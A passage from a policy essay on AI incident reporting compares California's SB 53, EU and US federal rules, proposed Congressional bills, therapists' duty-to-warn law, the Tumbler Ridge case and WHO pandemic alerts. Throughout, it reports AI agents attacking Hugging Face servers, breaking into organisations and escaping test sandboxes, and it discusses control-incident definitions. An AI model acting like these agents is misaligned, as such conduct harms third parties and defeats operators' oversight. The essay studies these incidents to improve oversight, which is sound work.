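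The Office of Emergency Services defended the law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's customer list, but it is a weaker defence here because the company's own models were the attackers.

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom added that SB 53 was designed to be updated. But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. The legislature would have to amend the law to change the definition of an incident.

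Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The attack caused no injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious property damage. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding.

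### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a way to share lessons across the industry. The EU's rules currently require neither independent investigations nor routine sharing of lessons.

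The alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue, was at least a near miss. Under such a rule with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, eleven days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after the attack began. The report might not have prevented the attack, but writing it would have required somebody to work out what the agents' messages meant.

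Reports can also prompt other companies to check their own records, as OpenAI's announcement did for Anthropic.

The C / L rule supports a low threshold for reporting. A confidential report takes some staff time and doesn't interrupt anyone's use of a model, so it is worth making even when a serious danger is fairly unlikely. But for three of its four kinds of incident, SB 53 requires a report only after harm has happened.

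One good objection is that if every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox counts, officials could receive thousands of reports and overlook the important ones. The 44 incidents METR documented would not have been too many to handle. If there were far more, a severity scale would help, and so would letting companies report minor cases in batches.

The other objection is that a candid report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details that help prevent the next incident, such as when engineers knew about a failure. GovAI therefore suggests testing safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that doesn't protect a company from the state's own lawyers.

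A reporting deadline also can't make companies detect incidents sooner. The Philadelphia police heard about the false murder tip from Anthropic's model in early October, soon after the company detected it, so even an immediate report would have saved only days. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. A 72-hour rule that covered the breach would have cut most of that delay.

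### What the federal government has asked for

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has rules on leaks of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no leak, no harm to consumers and no effect on investors.

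In October 2026, the White House tried to close this gap without a new law. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications by telling companies to disclose security incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

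At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that depends on government goodwill may well comply with such a demand, but the demand would be harder to enforce against a company that refused or disagreed about what counted as an incident.

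On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more precise definition in their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

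The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications fit the definition of a control incident. An agent's use of an opening left by human error can also fit it, and Anthropic's models got onto the internet through such an opening. Actions that an attacker causes, for instance by planting instructions for the agent to read, don't count as uninstructed.

These definitions are much better suited to early warning than California's, because they cover the failure of control rather than the injuries that follow. The agencies also advise developers to watch for channels through which agents could copy model weights. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during AI tests, but it is voluntary. Developers are supposed to set their own severity criteria, and the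 agencies leave severity scores for future work.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Force | Does it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Fines for large developers | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State law from 2027 | Probably not |
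| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU law | Unclear; OpenAI reported it |
| White House demand | Security incidents involving AI models | Immediately | No stated penalties | Yes |
| Federal incident practices | Control incidents and near misses | No binding deadline | Voluntary | Yes |

The details were still unsettled in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas that needed more work. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by a software company, says that the task force also advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting. If that account is right, the administration had moved within about a month from threatening companies to something closer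 to GovAI's safe harbour.

On 3 December, the White House published deadlines agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Unlike a reporting deadline, an auditor might find incidents that a company had missed, but only if the company gives it access to the right records.

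### From reporting dangers to blocking them

Three bills before Congress would let the government act on test results as well as receive them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

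- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

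The SAFE AI Act deals best with the problem OpenAI had with Astra, which had dangerous abilities before its release. A licence required only at release can't protect a company's own systems from a model in development, or stop someone from stealing that model. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a reason to prevent incidents that they might otherwise only have to report.

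Amodei's November plan is similar to that draft. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, so that testers have time to find problems before the model can pass them on. A good laboratory trial can take a year or more, so the wait would mainly help with faster tests and searches of past runs.

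OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to require developers, and the services that host AI models, to secure the systems they control. It supports government measures to help safety keep pace with capabilities.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The criticism has some merit, because large companies can absorb the cost of testing and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up, and a waiting period that applied to everyone could preserve the leading company's advantage. But the waiting period would also restrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them, as SB 53 does for many of its requirements, and by letting the government choose the evaluators.

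In California, by contrast, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, other business groups wanted amendments, and legislators narrowed the definition of an incident. Anthropic supported the bill. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is bad, and it makes more sense to check what the rule would require and of whom.

Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

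## What do duty-to-warn rules teach about imminence?

California requires more of psychotherapists than SB 53 requires of AI companies, because a therapist may have to act before anyone is hurt. The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, a 1976 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that in August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and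 Poddar killed her on 27 October.

The court had to decide only whether the parents could sue if all this was true, and it ruled that they could. People ordinarily have no duty to control another person's actions or warn about them, but the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates one. The duty begins when the therapist "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the victim, for instance by warning her or calling the police.

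The words "should determine" make the standard objective. A therapist can be liable for missing a danger that a competent colleague would have seen, as well as for seeing it and not warning anyone. A therapist who makes a reasonable judgement that turns out to be wrong is not negligent.

Imminence plays no part in this test. Poddar revealed his intent about two months before the killing, while his victim was on another continent, and the judges did not ask how soon he meant to act. Moore had called the police, which did not prevent the killing, but nobody warned the victim, who had the most reason to take a warning seriously.

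### Why poor predictions could still justify a warning

Professional bodies, including the American Psychiatric Association, told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Justice William Clark, who dissented, cited an estimate that hospitals confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. Later findings were only slightly more favorable. In 1993, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Among patients whose clinicians had worried about violence, 53% became violent, compared with 36% of similar patients whose clinicians had not. Predictions about female patients were no better than chance.

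The majority's answer was close to the C / L rule. The year before, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. A warning harms the patient much less than confinement does, so it requires much less certainty. If we take Clark's twenty-to-one figure at face value, about 5% of the people in question were dangerous. That is far too few to justify confining them all, but enough to justify a phone call about each. The majority called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved.

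Clark's better argument, stronger than the one about inaccuracy, was that the duty would increase violence. He expected patients who feared exposure to avoid treatment or hide their worst thoughts from the therapist. In the terms used earlier, he thought q, the chance that the response itself causes the disaster, was larger than the danger the response addressed.

*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested how duty-to-warn rules affect homicide. American states adopted different kinds of duty at different times, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates between states that adopted one and states that didn't. His model used fixed effects to remove lasting differences between states, such as some always being more violent than others. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%, and reported that the result held in his robustness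 checks.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule about therapists. If people who would otherwise be in treatment commit one homicide in ten, killings by this group would have to rise by half for the total to rise by 5%. The estimate may also reflect violence linked to crack cocaine, which rose and fell at different times in different places during the 1980s and early 1990s, when many states adopted their duties. Fixed effects don't remove changes of that kind. Econometricians, including Andrew Goodman-Bacon in 2021, have since shown that such models can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades. The estimate also links laws to deaths without showing that patients left therapy. It is a reason to take Clark's worry seriously, but the 5% figure is too uncertain to base a policy on.

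### From serious danger to a named victim

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California narrowed the duty to warn. The county was holding a juvenile offender who, according to LexPlug's summary of the case, had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him into his mother's custody without telling her about the threat, and he killed a boy who lived nearby. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no specific or readily identifiable child. They also doubted that general warnings would do much good, since there would be so many of them.

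Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. Nobody could have known which child was in danger, but the county knew the offender's mother would be looking after him, and warning her might have been enough. Tobriner was right that a warning is useful if it reaches someone who can prevent the harm, even if that person is not the victim.

California's legislature wrote section 43.92 of the Civil Code to limit therapists' liability under *Tarasoff*, according to Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*, a model jury instruction. Under the section, reproduced by FindLaw, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is immune. Therapists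 no longer have a general duty to predict violence, so the "should determine" half of the original test mostly no longer applies.

The California Legislature's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) later renamed this a duty to protect, while asking courts to interpret it as before. CAMFT, a therapists' association, explains in *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* that a separate rule gives therapists 24 hours to report such a threat to local police. The 24 hours run from the threat, however far off the planned attack may be.

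### Impending threats and present dangers

American intelligence agencies work under a stricter test of timing. Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires an agency to warn intended victims, or the people responsible for protecting them, when it has credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The victims don't have to be American, and they can be a group, so the agency doesn't need a name. It can withhold the warning, for example when giving it would unduly endanger the agency's sources or when the victim already knows about the threat.

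The United States said it had followed this policy in March 2024, when it told Russia about a planned attack in Moscow. The American embassy also publicly advised people to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. Vladimir Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Fifteen days after the embassy's notice, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The warning was right about the city and the kind of target but wrong about the timing, which an agency has to judge when deciding whether a threat is "impending".

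Environmental law handles this better. The main American statute on hazardous waste allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the US Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, though the harm may come later. KFC lost because it had cleaned up the contaminated soil before suing the former owners, so no danger remained. Ten years later, in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt*, a federal appeals court upheld an order that, at that stage, only made a company pay for a study of mercury in the Penobscot River. The company objected that nobody had proved serious harm, but the judges thought a reasonable prospect of serious harm from a near-term threat was enough.

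| Rule | What triggers it | Must the harm be close in time? | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff*, 1976 | A serious danger that the therapist saw or should have seen | No | The victim, the police or others who can protect the victim |
| Civil Code 43.92 | A serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | No | The victim and the police |
| Directive 191 | Credible, specific information about a killing, serious injury or kidnapping | Yes, it must be "impending" | The victims or their protectors |
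| Hazardous-waste law | Waste that may endanger health or the environment | No, but the threat must exist now | A court, which can order a study or a clean-up |

A theft of model weights would meet the environmental test as soon as the thief had a copy, because the threat would already exist, but it probably wouldn't meet the test in Directive 191 until somebody learned of a plan to use the weights.

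### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

An AI company has already had to decide whether to warn the police about one of its users. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

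The Wall Street Journal reported that automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence for human review, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the user's account. Some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it (cited in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by lawyers for the plaintiffs). OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see.

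This may even have been correct on the ordinary meaning of imminent, because the attack was eight months away. But in the other sense of the word, June was close to a last chance. By banning the account, OpenAI stopped her from using it but also lost sight of what she wrote there. She had a second account, which the company found only after police released her name. A ban is easy, but if the company does nothing else, the danger may continue where nobody is watching.

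OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that its criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. If the company discovered the same account today, it would notify the police. It also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

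O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that the work on the new criteria dated to "several months ago," so at least some of it preceded the attack. Her letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts that reviewers had cleared under the old rule. Lowering a threshold doesn't affect a closed case unless someone reopens it. AI developers have the same problem with test results, and Anthropic found its first three break-ins only when it searched its old runs.

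In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Seven families sued that month. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September (Bond, 2026), and British Columbia's government sued later in the month. The province argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026). It might have, but officers let Poddar go after Moore made such a call about him.

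The province's claim relies on *Tarasoff*, which no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. It has a point about its relationship with users, since a chatbot company has no clinical training and never agreed to treat anyone. Slobogin gives the best reply in *Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat*, though he was writing about people in general. He argues that if the duty is only to pass on a serious threat against an identified victim, the law could logically extend it to laypeople, who recognise such threats as well as clinicians do.

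Slobogin's argument still requires an identified victim, and the public evidence doesn't show that reviewers had one in June 2025. Under section 43.92, even a therapist might have had no duty to warn. The families may therefore have a stronger case under the original *Tarasoff* test, which depends on what a competent reviewer should have concluded.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her. They are less helpful to it on whether the company could have known, because a simple counter could detect a user with 1,800 refusals.

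A lower threshold would also cause harm. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so if OpenAI referred one in 100,000, police forces would receive thousands of names, mostly of people who would never hurt anyone. Armed officers would visit some users because of a short story they had written. Clark's worry also applies more directly here than anywhere else in AI, because people confide in chatbots, and some whom a chatbot would have persuaded to seek help may stop confiding in it.

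### From a patient to a test result

When the danger is the company's own model, the case for a duty to warn is in some ways stronger. The court in *Tarasoff* needed to find a special relationship because Moore was being asked to protect people from somebody else. The judges accepted the general principle that people owe care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers. A developer that trains a model, connects it to the internet and tells it to hack helps cause what follows. It also has no patient's trust to protect, although it may have security reasons to keep the details of a test private.

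The objective standard is the most useful part of duty-to-warn rules to borrow. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a software service as a message board on 27 June 2026 and let the run continue. Under a rule that depends on what the company concluded, they had nothing to report. Under a "should determine" rule, their duty would depend on whether competent staff with the same alerts would have recognised the danger. This standard also removes an incentive to test less, which a company has when it must report only the dangers it has identified.

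Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* but disagreed with the objective test. He asked "what standards?" a therapist was supposed to meet when the profession couldn't predict violence. That question is harder to answer for AI evaluations, a much younger field in which experts still disagree about what a virology score means. It is easier to answer for incidents, because competent security teams already know that an intruder with administrator-level control is serious, and October's federal guidance gives developers a definition of a control incident. Courts or regulators could therefore apply an objective standard to containment breaches now, and to capability results later, when experts agree more about how to read them.

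The requirement for an identifiable victim divides the cases in much the same way. Anthropic's models broke into particular organisations, some of which hadn't noticed, and each was as easy to identify as Tarasoff. The developer should warn such a victim as soon as it knows of the break-in. But nobody can name the victims of a model that might help someone make a virus. Under *Thompson*, the developer would then have no duty to warn, and the more people a danger threatened, the less likely anyone would be to have such a duty. Tobriner's approach works much better here, because the developer would have to tell whoever can still reduce the risk, such as the companies that screen DNA orders or the maintainers of software that a model has learnt to break.

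Giving a warning requires knowing whom to call. A therapist can call the police, who have legal powers and someone on duty at night. OpenAI had no direct contact with the Canadian police until after Tumbler Ridge, and it reported the breach of the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. A duty to warn about AI would achieve little until governments named a recipient with the expertise to understand a test result and the authority to act on it.

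A company also splits a single professional's role among several people. A red-teamer may find the problem, a second team may judge how serious it is, and executives decide what to do, so it can be unclear who "determined" anything. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in *Tarasoff*, where the director overruled Moore. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that, in the Tumbler Ridge case, leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police. The duty should therefore fall on the company, which should be treated as knowing whatever any of its staff knew, though this doesn't help an employee whose recommendation has been overruled.

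### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up this problem in June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A few weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act.

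They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their last and boldest request was that staff be able to go public without retaliation if the other channels failed, even if this meant revealing some confidential information. Staff should still protect trade secrets where they could.

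SB 53's whistleblower clause provides part of this, because it applies even when no law has been broken. Like the immunity that section 43.92 gives therapists, it protects people who warn on reasonable grounds even if they turn out to be wrong. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create US federal protection that also covers reports of dangers that break no law.

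But SB 53 protects only staff who work on these risks. It doesn't cover an engineer on another team who sees the same logs, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. It also wouldn't protect an OpenAI reviewer who saw another account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case and phoned the Canadian police against orders. An attack on that scale falls below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and foreign police are not among the authorities it lists.

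## What do pandemic alert levels teach about escalation?

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, each government keeps an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour, and WHO keeps one for governments, so a government that finds a dangerous new disease knows whom to call. WHO then judges whether to raise an international alarm. Many people thought it overreacted to a new influenza in 2009, and it was far too slow over Ebola in 2014. An AI alarm could likewise be an overreaction or come too late.

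### Six phases that measured spread

In 2009, WHO had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza:

| Phase | Where the virus had got to |
|---|---|
| 1 | It was circulating in animals, with no known human infections |
| 2 | An animal virus had infected people |
| 3 | People had fallen ill singly or in small clusters, but the virus did not spread well between them |
| 4 | It spread between people well enough to cause outbreaks in whole communities |
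| 5 | It was spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It was also causing community outbreaks in another region |

The WHO guidance called for preparation in phases 1 to 3 and a response in phases 4 to 6. As quoted in *The WHO Pandemic Phases*, it describes phase 5 as "a strong signal that a pandemic is imminent" and adds that little time remains to finish preparing. That covers both senses of imminence, since the pandemic is close and the time to prepare is about to run out.

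None of the phases depends on how ill the virus makes people. This made sense for H5N1, the bird flu that planners had in mind. It had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another, so planners already knew it was severe and needed to track whether it had begun to spread easily.

The virus that arrived instead was H1N1, or swine flu, which spread quickly but was usually mild. Laboratories confirmed the first cases in mid-April 2009. WHO went to phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths. The vast majority of patients did not need hospital care, according to the later review quoted in Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. When WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6, she said she expected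 the pandemic to be of moderate severity.

But the alert level was still phase 6, which activated vaccine contracts that several governments, including Britain's, had signed. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on its response, and its contract with its main vaccine supplier had no break clause.

A model that knows a lot about weapons but sits on an isolated server is like H5N1, because it could do terrible harm if it got out. A slow model copying itself across TV boxes is more like H1N1. Ranking both on a single scale would misplace one of them, so an AI alert should report separately how much harm a model could do and how far it has already spread.

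### What the review of 2009 concluded

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of spreading unjustified fear and wasting public money, and some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced its decisions. WHO had made this easier to believe by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. In May 2009 it had also removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, which looked as if it was loosening its definition just before declaring a pandemic.

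Harvey Fineberg, who led the American Institute of Medicine, chaired an independent review of WHO's response to the H1N1 pandemic. Its preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011). *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reports that the review also criticised WHO's secrecy and called its definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex". The reviewers' most worrying conclusion was that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which Fineberg repeats in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2015).

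I don't think phase 6 was a false alarm, because there was a pandemic and WHO applied its published criteria correctly. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated that 150,000 to 575,000 people died in the first year. That is about as many as ordinary influenza kills in a year, though far more of the dead were young. A vaccine takes around half a year to produce, so a government that waited to learn how severe the virus was would have had no vaccine to give people that autumn. By the C / L rule, ordering some vaccine was a reasonable bet.

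The mistake was to tie a very expensive response to an alert level that didn't measure severity, which determined whether the response was worthwhile. Contracts that released the doses in batches and allowed cancellation as evidence on severity came in would have kept most of the benefit for less money.

In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) that take account of how severe the disease is. It also told countries to stop basing their actions on the global phase. WHO (2013) explained that the phase is an average across the world, so during the alert phase one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing.

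This is sensible for countries, whose situations differ, but it means the alert level doesn't oblige anyone to act. An AI company can more easily commit to specific actions in advance, because it sets the level for its own models and knows its own circumstances. Governments reacting to a company's alert would need the freedom that WHO gave countries.

### Reporting before anyone is sure

The influenza phases say little about who must report what. The Regulations do, and their rules cover every kind of disease. The current text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). It sorts events into three groups:

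- **Always notify.** One case is enough for smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).
- **Always assess.** Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several others have shown that they can spread fast and do serious harm, so the government must put any event involving them through a set of four questions.
- **Assess if it might matter abroad.** Other events go through the same questions if they are of potential international concern, including those with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe respiratory disease that nobody can explain.

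The four questions are whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

No answer requires proof that many people have been hurt. The text's examples of a serious event include a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires harm to have occurred. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would probably have met a two-answer test adapted to AI, because the agents' message board was unexpected and their route into the company's network was serious.

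The deadlines also leave less room for delay than those in AI law. A country must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and it must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. Without the first limit, a government could delay notification indefinitely by never finishing its assessment. SB 53 leaves companies a similar loophole because it doesn't say how quickly they must investigate an alert.

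If a government has too little information to answer the questions, it should still keep WHO informed. WHO generally doesn't share what it learns with other countries until it declares an emergency or another exception applies, so a government loses less by reporting something that turns out to be harmless. If a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough. Before the amendments, the text used "may" instead of "should".

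### Who declares an emergency

After notification, the Director-General decides whether to raise the alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and might need a coordinated international response. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Director-General consults the affected country and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the country objects and the two can't agree within 48 hours, the process goes ahead without its agreement.

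Because of this separation, a doctor who reports a strange pneumonia doesn't have to decide whether it justifies disrupting world trade, and can report it on weaker evidence than a declaration would need. AI companies usually have their own staff do both jobs. When OpenAI's on-call team concluded on 27 June that the test could continue, nobody outside the company was in a position to disagree.

Since 19 September 2025, when the amendments took effect, there has been a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies only to a communicable disease that is already an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

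- It is spreading widely to and within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait until hospitals are full. The definition also fixes the main fault of phase 6, because H1N1 in June 2009 would easily have met the condition on spread but probably not the one on health systems.

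The United States rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. WHO appears never to have declared a pandemic emergency. Its first real occasion to consider declaring one came in May 2026, with an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

### A late alarm and a fast one

The West African Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014, and WHO declared an emergency four and a half months later, on 8 August. By then there were about 1,700 known cases and more than 900 deaths. Senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to emails the Associated Press published in 2015. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths. The response had cost $3.6 billion by the end of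 2015, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lost $2.2 billion in output that year, according to CDC and World Bank figures.

An earlier declaration wouldn't have prevented all of this, since the three countries had few doctors and laboratories. But the delay over Ebola still did more harm than the overreaction to H1N1 in 2009. Governments that overreacted were left with vaccine they couldn't use, while the delay let Ebola spread for months, with each case able to cause more.

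In 2015, an independent panel that examined the delay suggested adding an intermediate level so that WHO could mobilise help without declaring a full emergency. With only one level available, officials who feared its side effects had waited. The amended Regulations instead added a level above the existing one, which doesn't help officials who find the existing one too drastic.

In 2026, WHO moved much faster. On 15 May, Congolese laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 17 May, two days before the Emergency Committee met. Tedros told reporters that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before the committee met (WHO, 2026).

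WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed only eight confirmed Congolese cases, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, but gave reasons to think the true outbreak was much larger. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, two unconnected travellers had fallen ill in Uganda's capital, and at least four health workers had died. A good AI notice could closely follow this document, which goes through each part of the definition, gives the evidence for it, admits large uncertainties, and explains why they were a reason to act.

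Yet the epidemic became the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. By 17 November it had caused 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The declaration was fast, but health officials had been slow to detect the outbreak. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) found that it was five times as large at confirmation as the West African outbreak had been at that stage. The most widely available tests in the Congo don't reliably detect the Bundibugyo species, and staff had to send samples across the country to Kinshasa. Fighting in the area also made samples hard to collect.

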